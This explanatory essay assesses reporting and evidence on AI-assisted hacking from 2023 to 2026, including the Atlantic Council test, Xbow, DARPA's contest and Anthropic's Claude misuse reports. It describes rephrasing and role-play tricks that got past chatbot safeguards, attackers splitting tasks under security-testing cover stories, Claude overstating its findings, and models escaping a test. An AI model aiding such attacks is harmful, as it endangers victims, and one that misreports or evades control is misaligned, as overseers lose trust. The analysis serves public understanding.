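# Kevin Collier's reporting on AI-enabled hacking since 2023

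## Who is Kevin Collier, and what was known about AI and hacking in 2023 and 2024?

Kevin Collier covers cybersecurity for the American broadcaster NBC News. Since 2023 his work has included assessing claims that artificial intelligence helps people hack. These claims range from chatbots correcting a fraudster's English to AI systems breaking into networks with little human direction. Almost all of them concern large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and can write, summarise and produce computer code. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, is a chatbot built on an LLM. This account relies on other outlets' descriptions of the NBC articles and on Collier's public posts, not on the articles themselves.

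NBC hired Collier in April 2020 to report on national security, cybersecurity and disinformation, according to *NBC News hires Collier for biz/media/tech team* (Roush, 2020). He had already worked at CNN and covered cybersecurity for BuzzFeed News. When BuzzFeed hired him, Mic noted in *BuzzFeed hires 2 to build out cybersecurity, AI coverage* that he had presented evidence that Guccifer 2.0, an online persona that had leaked internal emails from the Democratic National Committee, was Russian and "not really a hacker". That work was similar to the later task of checking companies' claims about AI.

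In February 2024 Collier was the guest on *Beyond the Headlines*, an episode of a podcast for security professionals made by the email-security company Proofpoint. Proofpoint billed him as NBC's "first and only dedicated cybersecurity reporter", writing for a mainstream audience. It did not list AI among the episode's subjects, which included romance scams, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until someone pays), fraudulent texts and emails, and persuading stakeholders to prioritize such topics. Headline choices probably matter more at NBC than at a trade publication, because NBC has only one reporter on the beat and most of its readers cannot check technical claims themselves.

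### The stages of an attack

Security specialists break an attack into stages, often using MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 stages. Hamin and Scott (2024) condensed these to five in *Hacking with AI*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. An LLM can help attackers in different ways at each stage. The best examples from the period come from Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), a threat report, which is a company's published account of misuse or attacks it says it has detected.

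The attacker first chooses a target and learns who works there, what their email addresses are, and which software the organisation runs. An LLM can collect and summarise this kind of public information. Microsoft found that a North Korean group it calls Emerald Sleet used LLMs to identify think tanks and experts on North Korea. LLMs added less when attackers probed the target's network directly, because free scanning tools were already widely available.

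The attacker next needs a way in, and there are two main routes. One is to deceive a person, for example by phishing, which is the use of deceptive messages to make someone reveal information or open a harmful file. LLMs are good at writing fluent messages in any language, and an Iranian group, Crimson Sandstorm, used one to generate a phishing message that posed as coming from an international development agency. The other route is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. This requires an exploit, which is code or a method that takes advantage of the flaw. LLMs of 2023 could explain a published vulnerability and draft a simple exploit, but they were poor at finding zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that the software's maker does not yet know about and for which no fix exists.

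A stolen password or a working exploit gives the attacker a foothold, usually on a machine of little value. The attacker then has to gain further privileges and move to more valuable systems. An LLM can supply commands for this and help when they fail, and Microsoft saw a Chinese group, Charcoal Typhoon, asking for roughly this kind of help.

Then the attacker tries to copy data out without setting off an alarm. An LLM can sort through the victim's files and pick out the valuable ones. An attacker who wants money then extorts the victim by encrypting the files, threatening to publish them, or both. In 2023, chatbots generally refused open requests for ransomware, but they would write its parts through separate, harmless-looking requests from someone who already knew what the parts were. Many criminals didn't need this help because they could buy ready-made ransomware from other criminals.

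That was the situation in 2023 and early 2024. Defense One's *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the security company Check Point had found AI in use at every stage of an attack, though hacking was not yet fully autonomous.

### Three claims under one name

People use "AI hacking" to mean quite different things. The weakest claim is that hackers use LLMs for the same ordinary tasks as office workers, such as translating, looking things up, and fixing code. Records of what known hackers typed into a chatbot are enough to establish this.

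A stronger claim is that AI gives attackers uplift, meaning that they can do more with AI than with the tools available without it. Records of use cannot establish this, because a hacker who asks a chatbot for a script might have found the same script in five minutes with a search engine. Establishing uplift requires comparing similar people attempting similar tasks with and without AI.

The strongest claim is that AI carries out the attack. This involves an AI agent, which is an LLM connected to tools so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal. In an agentic operation, an agent carries out several steps of an attack itself, with people directing it to varying degrees. To establish that an attack was agentic, an investigator needs a record detailed enough to show who or what did each step.

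The announcements of 14 February 2024 show how easily ordinary use, uplift and agentic operations can be confused. That day Microsoft and OpenAI jointly described five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia that had used OpenAI's models. Microsoft found ordinary use. It described attackers treating AI as "another productivity tool" and had identified no significant attacks that employed the LLMs it monitored closely. But the headline of Bajak's (2024) Associated Press story, *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use*, ended, as Fortune ran it, with the words "generative AI in offensive cyberattacks", which a reader could take to mean an agentic operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) also addressed uplift and judged it low, saying that GPT-4, the company's best model at the time, offered "only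 limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what public tools without AI could already do. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the baseline, which many statements about AI and hacking leave out, and cited earlier tests with outside security experts in support.

Three weeks earlier, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cybersecurity, had published the period's most systematic official estimate of how much AI would help attackers. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* rates this uplift over the following two years for each stage of an attack and each type of attacker. The ratings, from lowest to highest, are minimal, moderate, "uplift" and significant.

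| Stage | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms that sell to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching a target | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Phishing and other deception | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Moving through a network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
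| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

These are forecasts by analysts with access to classified intelligence, and the public version includes no measurements to support them. They also rest on the stated assumption that there would be no breakthrough in AI within the two years. NCSC expected AI to help attackers most with writing to people and least with working inside someone else's network. It thought the more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025.

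### What Rob Joyce said, and what NBC led with

The press reported Rob Joyce's remarks more readily than any other official's. Joyce was then director of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign networks and helps defend American ones. He had spent 34 years there and had once run its elite hacking unit.

On 11 April 2023 Joyce spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. When the interviewer suggested that ChatGPT would improve phishing messages, Joyce agreed at once. The transcript, CSIS's *A Conversation on Cybersecurity with NSA's Rob Joyce*, shows that he then went further than the question. He said that the technology would not automate all attacks within the next year, and that nobody could hand it a piece of software and get back every zero-day exploit. On whether some kind of super AI would replace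 hackers, he said "certainly not in the near term", but he said that hackers who used AI would be "much more effective" and would outperform those who did not. Colin Demarest, who covered the event for the defence press, reported both the limits Joyce described and the advantage he expected AI to give hackers.

Joyce ruled out large-scale agentic operations for the time being, but predicted that hackers would use AI in ordinary ways and that it would make them more capable. His forecast was careful, but he offered no cases to support it.

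Nine months later, on 9 January 2024, Joyce reported observations about AI at a conference at Fordham University in New York, according to Fordham Now, the university's news site. He said hackers were using it to write better English to their victims. The NSA was also "starting to see" less capable people use it to guide their operations, which improved the technical side of their hacking. He also said that in the near term AI was "absolutely an advantage for the defense". As an example, he cited Chinese intruders in American pipelines and transport systems, who avoided conventional malware and used accounts that looked authorised. Machine learning could pick out those accounts because they did not behave as real staff do. This differs from using a chatbot, so it does not directly cancel out the benefits to hackers that he described. His remark about less capable people had the largest implications,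 because he was well placed to know whether AI was making them better at hacking. Fordham Now reported no numbers or examples from him to support it.

NBC News covered Joyce's warning that month. SoS-VO's *NSA Official Warns of Hackers Using AI to Perfect Their English* summarizes that story on the site of the Science of Security Virtual Organization, an online hub for security researchers. It credits NBC News but names no reporter, so the story may not be Collier's. The headline and opening were about criminals and foreign intelligence services using chatbots to pass as native English speakers in phishing and propaganda. The one-paragraph summary mentions neither the guidance for less capable hackers nor the advantage for defenders, though the full article may well have included both.

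NBC's choice of lead was defensible. Joyce himself had put the point about English first, and it was the best supported of the three. Two weeks later, NCSC also noted that AI removes the translation and spelling mistakes that often give phishing away. The point was useful to a general audience too, because people who had learned to spot fraud by its bad grammar needed to know that this method was becoming less reliable. But readers of the headline would have learned only about ordinary use and nothing about uplift, on which Joyce's comments were more alarming. If NBC got the emphasis wrong in January 2024, it was by being too cautious.

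### The Atlantic Council's test

Hamin and Scott published their report that February, and it remains the most useful single account of what outsiders could establish at the time. At every stage they asked two questions. Does AI make skilled attackers better? And does it let in people who could not have mounted an attack before? They took most of their answers from existing research, but they also ran a small test, set out in the online edition, DFRLab's *Hacking with AI*. (DFRLab is the Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab.)

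In June 2023, four participants in a study spent a week on online puzzles that teach the basics of breaking into computer systems. Three of them had no coding experience. On each level, a participant used either ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, or Google Search and other web resources. ChatGPT was quick at small, well-defined jobs, such as producing the command that finds a particular string in a set of files. Its safeguards tended to block blunt questions, like how to gain full control of a machine, though several participants got past them by rephrasing. Strategies such as asking it to play a clown who made balloon animals in the shape of the malicious input worked unreliably.

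ChatGPT's errors did more damage than its refusals. One puzzle required participants to undo an encryption step, and ChatGPT's answer had 25 of its 30 characters in the right place, including those at both ends, so the mistake was easy to miss. One participant lost more than an hour after trusting a wrong value of this kind. The same person called the chatbot's approachable manner "a false comfort" and thought users at least learned some suspicion from the conflicting results of a Google search. Hamin and Scott concluded that ChatGPT was not yet ready to be a novice hacker's co-pilot.

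Four people are far too few to quantify uplift, and GPT-3.5 was no longer OpenAI's best model even then. But the study made the right comparison for testing uplift, between beginners using an LLM and beginners using a search engine. Neither Joyce nor NCSC had published such a comparison.

The research Hamin and Scott reviewed supported the same conclusion. In two studies of phishing, emails written by LLMs drew fewer clicks than emails written by people. The human writers in both studies were fairly expert, so the results provide little evidence about beginners or criminals writing in a foreign language, the people Hamin and Scott expected to gain. The evidence that LLMs help find vulnerabilities was weaker still. A 2023 study found that GPT-3.5 was not significantly better at spotting flaws in Java code than a dummy classifier that guessed based on how common each flaw was.

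Hamin and Scott disagreed with NCSC on two points. NCSC expected AI to give novices no extra help in moving through a network. Hamin and Scott thought it might help a little, having watched novices get useful file-search commands from ChatGPT. They also objected that NCSC had not explained how AI would help attackers take data out. That was slightly unfair, since NCSC had suggested that AI's ability to summarise data quickly would help attackers identify what was worth stealing.

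Hamin and Scott found no evidence yet that an LLM could complete multiple stages of an attack without human intervention. Their best figures came from a benchmark of 27 models working as agents. GPT-4, the strongest, succeeded at 42 percent of command-line tasks and 29 percent of web-browsing tasks. An attacker might accept that failure rate when researching targets, where mistakes matter little, but could not rely on such a model for a whole operation. Hamin and Scott did not expect these limits to last. They said better models would add most to the danger in finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, and they called a model able to chain several stages together an extreme risk.

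The change on vulnerabilities came within two years. In September 2025, Joyce, who had left government by then, told a Google security conference that AI had already outpaced humans at finding software flaws, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Collier had changed his mind about AI hacking that August.

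## Why did Collier decide in August 2025 that AI hacking had become real?

In August 2025 Collier wrote on Bluesky, a social network, that he had spent years rolling his eyes at exaggerated claims about AI and hacking, but that hackers "of every stripe" were now using LLMs. That month NBC News published an article that made the same case and declared that the era of AI hacking had arrived. *Report claims 'the era of AI hacking has arrived'*, by Nathaniel Mott of Tom's Hardware, is the fullest outside account of the NBC article, though Mott was not persuaded. He credits NBC without naming a reporter, but the NBC article's central claim matches Collier's post almost word for word.

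NBC claimed that "hackers of seemingly every stripe" had begun to use AI tools, including cybercriminals, spies, researchers and corporate defenders. It conceded that LLMs were "still error-prone" but said they had become very good at following instructions in ordinary language, turning plain language into code, and picking out or summarising documents.

Collier decided AI hacking had become real because of how widely AI was being used, not because of any single feat. This is a claim about adoption, the weakest of the three meanings of "AI hacking". "Hackers" here also includes people paid to protect networks, which someone who read only the headline might not realize.

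### What the examples support

The most serious example came from the war in Ukraine, where Russian hackers had built AI into malware that searched victims' computers for sensitive files to send back to Moscow. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (October 2025) describes what appears to be the same malware, which Ukraine's computer emergency response team found in July. The malware used an LLM to write commands during the attack, both to survey a machine and to steal data, which makes it a rudimentary agentic operation. It is weak evidence that AI made the hackers more capable, because an ordinary script can also search a disk for documents, and Mott pointed out that nobody knew whether the AI had found anything worth stealing. Google later reported seeing Russian military hackers use AI to write malware scripts aimed at Ukrainian targets, according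 to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025).

CrowdStrike, a security company, was using AI to help people who thought they had been hacked. This is ordinary use, and by a defender.

Google was using AI to find vulnerabilities, most famously with Big Sleep, an agent that searches software for unknown flaws. Big Sleep had found its first real one by November 2024, according to Google's *A summer of security*. In August 2025 Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, announced the first 20 vulnerabilities that Google had reported with Big Sleep's help, according to TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues in open source software*. If Google's staff would otherwise have missed those flaws, or found them later, that is uplift for defenders. But Google gave outsiders little information to check its claims. Its boldest was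 that Big Sleep had discovered a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, that only attackers knew about. Google refused SecurityWeek's request for technical details, so it remained unclear what Google's intelligence staff had told the agent beforehand, or how they knew that attackers might use the flaw.

Xbow, a startup, published much more. Its product is an agent that tests websites and other online systems for flaws. In June 2025 it took first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report vulnerabilities, often for money. Xbow's *The Road to Top 1* gives the status of the nearly 1,060 reports it submitted. Companies had resolved 130 and accepted another 303, but had not fixed most of those 303. They had marked 208 as duplicates, 36 as not applicable and 209 as "informative", which roughly means they did not consider them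 vulnerabilities needing action. Most of the rest were still pending. Xbow wrote in the same post that the companies had confirmed every submission as a real security issue, which contradicts its own figures.

An acceptance rate of about 41 percent is still respectable, and the companies judging the reports had no obvious reason to favor Xbow. Xbow's staff helped work out which targets the rules allowed, and they reviewed each report before submission because HackerOne required it. Xbow also checked whether the flaws its LLM reported were real. To confirm cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser, it sent an automated browser to the page to see whether the code ran. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who led the work, said he hoped he had given an audience "lots of good reasons not to trust language models" on such questions, according to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven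 pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*.

Of NBC's examples, Xbow is the best evidence that an agent could carry out several steps of hacking by itself. But it worked with permission and did not have to hide, move through a network or steal anything. Its rank also depended a good deal on how many reports it submitted. Waisman (2025), in *XBOW on HackerOne*, announced that Xbow had ranked first worldwide for the second quarter and would now stop competing for leaderboard position. He described the product as an aid that does routine work for human testers, which is a more modest claim than the ranking might suggest.

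The article's most useful caution came from Adkins, who told NBC she had not "seen anybody find something novel" with AI. It was "just kind of doing what we already know how to do", she said, though she expected that to change. She probably meant that AI had not found a new kind of flaw or a new way of attacking, since she had announced 20 new vulnerabilities the same month. A vulnerability can be unknown to a program's maker and still belong to a type that testers have hunted for decades. Mott read the remark more broadly, concluding that AI "hasn't found many interesting vulnerabilities on its own". Yet Xbow found an unknown flaw in GlobalProtect, a product that companies use for remote access to their networks, and it affected more than 2,000 machines.

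Mott's account gives at least one example each for the spies, the researchers and the defenders, but none for the cybercriminals. That gap is harder to excuse, though the full article may have included an example. That August, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a criminal had used Claude to run an extortion campaign.

### Was it too early to say so?

Mott thought it "a bit early" to declare an era of AI hacking, chiefly because hackers were often using AI as a "force multiplier" and not as a fully automated solution. But a force multiplier still makes hackers more capable, so Mott was conceding that AI helped them while disputing that it had fully automated hacking, a stronger claim that NBC's sentence about adoption had not made.

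A critic on Bluesky argued that using LLMs is not "hacking with AI". That is fair for a spy who has a chatbot tidy up an email, but not for malware that gets its commands from an LLM during the attack, or for Xbow. The objection has some merit as a criticism of the headline, since most readers would take "AI hacking" to mean that the AI does the hacking.

Mott's best evidence came from Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a free tool for transferring data that runs on more than 20 billion devices. Stenberg complained in the blog post *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20 percent of the security reports curl had received that year were "AI slop", meaning confident accounts of flaws that did not exist. About 5 percent of all reports described genuine vulnerabilities, a much lower share than in earlier years. Each report took three or four people between half an hour and three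 hours, and some of them had only about three hours a week for curl.

These percentages describe a small number of reports, perhaps 50 or 60 by early July, since curl was receiving about two a week. Roughly three were genuine and about eleven were obvious slop. The slop that Stenberg could identify doesn't account for the low success rate, because only about 6 percent of the other reports were genuine. He also blamed "human slop," though he suspected that much of it involved AI.

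The flood of bad AI-written reports shows that plenty of people were trying to find vulnerabilities with LLMs, as NBC had said. But it is evidence against the idea that LLMs help people who cannot check the answers, such as the novices in the Atlantic Council's test. Xbow, which had skilled staff and automatic checks, did far better, although its targets were so different from curl that the two success rates are not really comparable.

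Stenberg's view changed within a year. He shut down curl's bug bounty, which offered rewards for vulnerability reports, on 1 February 2026, then went back to HackerOne in March. In April, he wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was "not a problem anymore". Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and almost all of them were written with some help from AI. Of all reports, 15 to 16 percent were confirmed vulnerabilities, which matched or exceeded the rate before AI. In an informal poll, people from more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend.

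The dates matter for judging the August article. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (May 2026), Stenberg estimated that AI scanning tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, probably including a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. That period began between July and September 2025, so better tools started finding real faults in curl while Mott was citing it as evidence that AI bug hunting did not work, or very soon afterwards.

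AI tools still overstated their findings. In November 2026, a scanner run by Anthropic sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that his team had confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs. The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described. Even so, curl had by then confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, as many as its bug bounty had brought in between 2019 and July 2025.

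None of this measures what attackers did, although Stenberg warned that "bad guys" could use the same tools to find the same flaws before overstretched projects fixed them. But it does mean that the best evidence for calling the headline premature was soon out of date. The objections did little to weaken the claim about adoption. They were stronger against the headline, because a handful of examples from different fields cannot establish that an era has begun. NBC, at least in Mott's account, also gave no estimate of how many hackers used AI or how much it helped them.

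### Schneier's stronger reading of the same summer

In October, Bruce Schneier, a widely read security writer, drew a considerably stronger conclusion from much of the same evidence. He and his co-authors, Gadi Evron and Heather Adkins, argued in an essay that over the summer "hackers proved the concept, industry institutionalized it, and criminals operationalized it," and that AI agents "now rival and sometimes surpass even elite human hackers in sophistication." Adkins's involvement is surprising because she had told NBC in August that AI was doing only what people already knew how to do.

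The essay is partly compatible with that remark. It argues that an agent can be useful without beating a person at everything, and that an advantage in speed, scale, scope or sophistication is enough. An agent that runs through known methods on thousands of targets has an advantage in speed and scale. But the essay's evidence that agents surpass elite hackers in sophistication is weaker than it looks.

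The essay credits Xbow with "over 1,000 new vulnerabilities", but that was the number of reports it submitted. Of those, 208 were duplicates, and Xbow's breakdown shows that companies had accepted only 433 by the time the breakdown was published.

The other large number comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to the essay, seven teams found 54 new vulnerabilities in a target system in four hours of computing. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) explains that the organisers had planted these synthetic flaws. The teams' systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a study of the contest based on its records and the teams' code, add that people wrote most of the planted flaws by hand and modelled them on old ones. The target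 was a collection of real open-source programs, including curl, rather than a single system.

The four-hour figure is also doubtful. It may come from Cybersecurity Dive, which reported that each team received four hours of cloud computing time. Zhang and colleagues write that the final lasted around 143 hours and that each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of LLM credits. The two figures may measure different things, but "four hours" is a misleading measure of the effort.

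To score for finding a flaw in the contest, a system had to produce an input that made the program misbehave, for instance by crashing. It did not have to break in, and such an input falls well short of a working exploit. The systems also relied on fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program altered inputs until something goes wrong. Two of the seven teams relied on it entirely for this part of the task, using LLMs only to assist.

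The contest results were still impressive. The systems ran without human help, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They found 86 percent of the planted flaws, up from 37 percent in the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 real vulnerabilities, which is the figure to compare with the essay's 54.

The essay's claim that criminals had "operationalized" AI hacking rested on a few cases, including the Claude extortion campaign and a hacker who used Claude to create and sell ransomware. Later reporting suggests that most criminals were slower to adopt it. In May 2026, Google described what may be the first known case of criminals using AI to find and weaponize a zero-day, according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026). As late as that July, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported signs that cybercriminals were moving beyond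 experiments and starting to put the tools to real use. This reporting is consistent with NBC's more limited statement in August 2025 that criminals had started to work with AI, but it is harder to reconcile with the essay's claim.

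## How much can a news story based on an AI company's threat report establish?

NBC News reported on the Claude extortion campaign in late August 2025. The story may not be Collier's, since a summary of it in the Malaysian newspaper Daily Express, *Hacker exploits AI chatbot in unprecedented cybercrime spree* (2025), names no NBC reporter. According to the summary, one hacker used Claude to research, break into and extort at least 17 organisations over three months. It calls this the first publicly known case of a hacker relying almost entirely on a leading AI tool to automate a whole criminal operation, from finding vulnerable targets to drafting ransom notes.

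Nearly everything in that account came from Anthropic, through its threat report and remarks by Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence. The summary mentions no victim, police force or other company that confirmed any of it.

### What Anthropic saw and what it inferred

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a hacker who used Claude Code, an AI agent for programmers. The hacker gave the agent a file of standing instructions, with a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude then helped at every stage of the attack. It looked for weak points, collected passwords, moved through networks, disguised malicious programs and copied data out. It also sorted the stolen files, used the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Ransomware gangs usually encrypt their victims' files, but this hacker instead threatened to publish the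 stolen data.

Anthropic was well placed to know most of this, because a user's instructions and the results of Claude's commands pass through its systems. The resulting record also separates what the agent did from what the hacker typed.

The same record is weaker evidence of who the hacker was and what happened to the victims. Klein thought one person outside the United States ran the campaign, but several people can share an account. Anthropic also concluded that a single operator could now have the impact of an entire criminal team. That is a claim about how much AI helps, and Anthropic offered no comparison with a similar hacker working without Claude.

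Even the number of victims involved some inference. Anthropic wrote that the campaign had "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations, a word missing from the NBC story as the Daily Express retells it. Part of the evidence was probably Claude's own account of what it had achieved. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a later report on a different campaign, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude "frequently overstated findings" and sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work. The August case study does not mention this problem, but if it occurred there too, some of the 17 may have suffered less than Claude told the hacker.

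The dates do not match either. NBC gave the period as three months, while The Japan Times (2025), following Anthropic's wording, gave it as "the last month". Perhaps the campaign lasted three months and the 17 organisations were those attacked in the latest month. But Anthropic wrote in November that it had identified the case in June, which is hard to reconcile with "the last month" in a report published in late August.

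Outsiders could not settle any of this, because Anthropic did not name the victims and shared technical indicators, the traces that help others recognise the same attacker, only with "key partners". It labelled the ransom notes and other exhibits in its report as simulated. NBC reported some of these limits, including that Anthropic would not identify the organisations and that nobody knew how many had paid.

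The weakest part of the story was its account of how much the AI had done by itself. Klein had told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", a remark quoted by OODA Loop. But in November Anthropic wrote that humans in the same campaign had "remained very much in the loop directing operations", and that the hacker had begun with compromised VPNs, which staff use to connect to a company's network from outside. By then Anthropic had a more autonomous attack to announce, and the contrast made the new one more striking. NBC could not have known in August what Anthropic would write in November, but it could have asked which steps the hacker had approved, corrected or done by hand.

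### Thirty targets and "80 to 90 percent"

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected what it described as a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. After a ten-day investigation, it had confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. That wording is more careful than the August report's because it separates the organisations the hackers targeted from those they got into.

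People chose the targets. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and gave these tasks to several copies of Claude. People also approved the most important steps, such as moving from research to breaking in, using stolen passwords to go further into a network, and deciding which data to take.

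Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical work" independently. It based this on the pace and volume of requests, which peaked at several operations per second. No person types that fast, so the pace is good evidence that software was running the attack. But pace alone doesn't show what percentage of the work AI did, and Anthropic did not explain what it was counting.

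The human share of the work depends on how it is measured. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spends one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the system behind it, while a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The person therefore accounts for about 1 to 14 percent of the time. The human share would presumably be much smaller if measured by requests, but it is large if measured by decisions about whether the attack should go ahead, because a person made them. "80 to 90 percent" is best read as Anthropic's impression of how the work was divided.

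Claude's errors also made it less independent. Anthropic acknowledged that the attackers had to check all its claimed results carefully, and called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Magonia's *A.I. Cybersecurity Tool Marketing*, a blog post by a specialist in detecting intrusions, emphasises this weakness. Its author accepted that the campaign had happened but thought the danger was more ordinary than talk of AI super-threats suggested: one skilled operator could do the work of ten, and less skilled attackers could manage more complicated attacks. The author argued that defenders could still catch both with existing methods, because intruders have to do recognisable things inside a network whether or not an AI is directing them. This objection to the significance of the 80 to 90 percent figure would stand even if the figure were exact.

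The attribution to China is harder to assess. Anthropic made it with "high confidence", according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), but the 13-page report gives no evidence for it. It also doesn't list the attackers' servers or files, which other security companies could have looked for in their own records.

Some coverage claimed more than Anthropic had. Axios wrote that the company had uncovered what it said was the first documented case of a "fully automated cyberattack". Anthropic had described an attack "largely executed without human intervention" and had explained why it was not fully autonomous. NBC's August story had a similar fault, partly because of Klein's own remarks.

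### Why companies publish, and why reporters need them

An AI company sees only its own users, and only the misuse it detects among them. A hacker who runs an open model on a private machine will never appear in its reports. Anthropic conceded in November that it sees only its own users, but added that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior" across the leading models. It gave no evidence from any other model.

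It is risky to read a trend into Anthropic's threat reports. The August 2025 report contained ten case studies. Malpedia's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a catalogue entry for the November report, also lists Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse and attaches 37 group labels to it. Misuse may well have grown that much, but Anthropic may also have become better at finding it or decided to publish more.

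The company chooses which cases to publish, and a dramatic one makes its product look powerful and its staff vigilant. Constellation Research, an analyst firm, judged in *Anthropic* (2025), its note on the August report, that Anthropic was "winning enterprise credibility with the transparency". Anthropic ends its November report by urging security teams to use AI for defence, something it sells.

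These incentives push in different directions, though. It is embarrassing for a company to admit that its product helped someone extort health-care providers, and one that cared only about its image might have kept quiet. In February 2024 OpenAI had played down how much its models helped hackers, which also suited its interests. A reader therefore cannot tell from a company's interest alone whether its report overstates or understates the threat.

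The best argument for covering these reports is that only the AI company has the logs. A victim's security team can see commands arriving on its network but usually cannot tell whether a person or an agent wrote them. If Anthropic had said nothing, the public would probably never have learned that Claude was involved in either campaign. A newsroom that waited for independent confirmation would have missed the first good evidence of agentic operations. It seems better to publish promptly, attribute the claims clearly and press the company for details that would not help attackers, such as how many victims have confirmed a break-in and whether any outside expert has examined the logs.

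Readers should not extend that patience to a figure with no comparable records behind it. A working paper from MIT Sloan and Safe Security, a company that sells security products, stated that 80.83 percent of recorded ransomware events in 2024 "were attributed to threat actors utilizing AI". It drew on about 2,800 incidents, according to Magonia. Kevin Beaumont, a researcher who tracks ransomware groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" because it described almost every major group as using AI and provided no evidence. Another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, said he laughed out loud at the title. MIT Sloan then removed references to the paper from an article on its website and said the paper was being updated after recent reviews. No corrected figure appears to have followed, so nobody should cite the old one as a finding.

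The claim would have been flawed even with better evidence about the groups. As worded, its figure, given to two decimal places, counts every attack by any group that uses AI for anything, so a gang that once used a chatbot to tidy up an email would add all its attacks to the total. The paper's title then called these attacks "AI-Driven", which made ordinary use of AI sound close to an agentic operation.

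### What other observers found in 2026

The May 2026 case in which criminals used an LLM to find a zero-day also rests on one company's account, and that company, Google, kept most of its evidence private. O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *‘It’s here’* that the flaw let attackers bypass two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, in a popular system administration tool. Google alerted the affected company and law enforcement, and disrupted the plan before it caused damage. It would not name the tool, the criminals or the model, though it thought the model was probably neither its own Gemini nor Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

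Google was therefore probably working from traces the hackers had left, not from its own customers' conversations. If Google read them correctly, the case is better evidence of uplift than the extortion campaign, because fewer people can find an unknown flaw than can write a ransom note. But it concerns only one step, and nothing in O'Brien's account shows an agent carrying out the rest of the attack.

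Two other investigations in 2026 did not depend on what an AI company chose to release. AI coding tools log the user's instructions on the machine where they run, and Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco, collected logs and other files that hackers had carelessly left behind. Talos found that how much AI helped depended largely on the hacker's existing skill. Novices got tools that technically worked but that they could not improve, while experts built things that astonished the Talos researchers.

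The failures in these files are as informative as the successes. One beginner, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, had a model write software for flooding websites with traffic. The model began to resist only after it had supplied the basic tool. A Portuguese speaker's agent tried about 1.9 million passwords and never logged in. A Spanish speaker's agent copied the database of an app with more than 1,300 users.

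The most autonomous system Talos found was Hephaestus, a collection of more than a dozen specialised agents. It could take an operation from researching a target to securing lasting access without human action, and its operators broke into a series of organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia. Hephaestus is the study's strongest evidence for a shift to agentic operations. Talos instead based its claim that "the era of agentic attackers has effectively arrived" on an incident in which AI models escaped from an authorised test. It called malicious intent "the only missing ingredient", although Hephaestus's operators already seem to have had that intent.

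The Talos study has its own biases, since Cisco sells security products and the study covers only hackers careless enough to leave their files where Talos could find them. Talos did not publish how many logs it collected or what share of the attacks succeeded, so the study cannot show how common any of this is.

The Aurora ransomware case comes closest to supplying what NBC lacked in August 2025. Gambit Security, a startup in Tel Aviv, found a server the gang had accidentally exposed to the internet. It held 28 chat sessions between the hackers and an agent in Cursor, a coding tool owned by SpaceX. Satter (2026), in *Russian-Speaking Cybercriminals Used SpaceX's Cursor AI Tool to Hack Seven Firms*, reports that Reuters read parts of the chats itself and identified six of the victims, including a Belgian maker of cleaning products and a German maker of garage doors. An updated version of the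 story, BNN Bloomberg's *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (2026), adds that a second security company, CloudSEK, had published a report.

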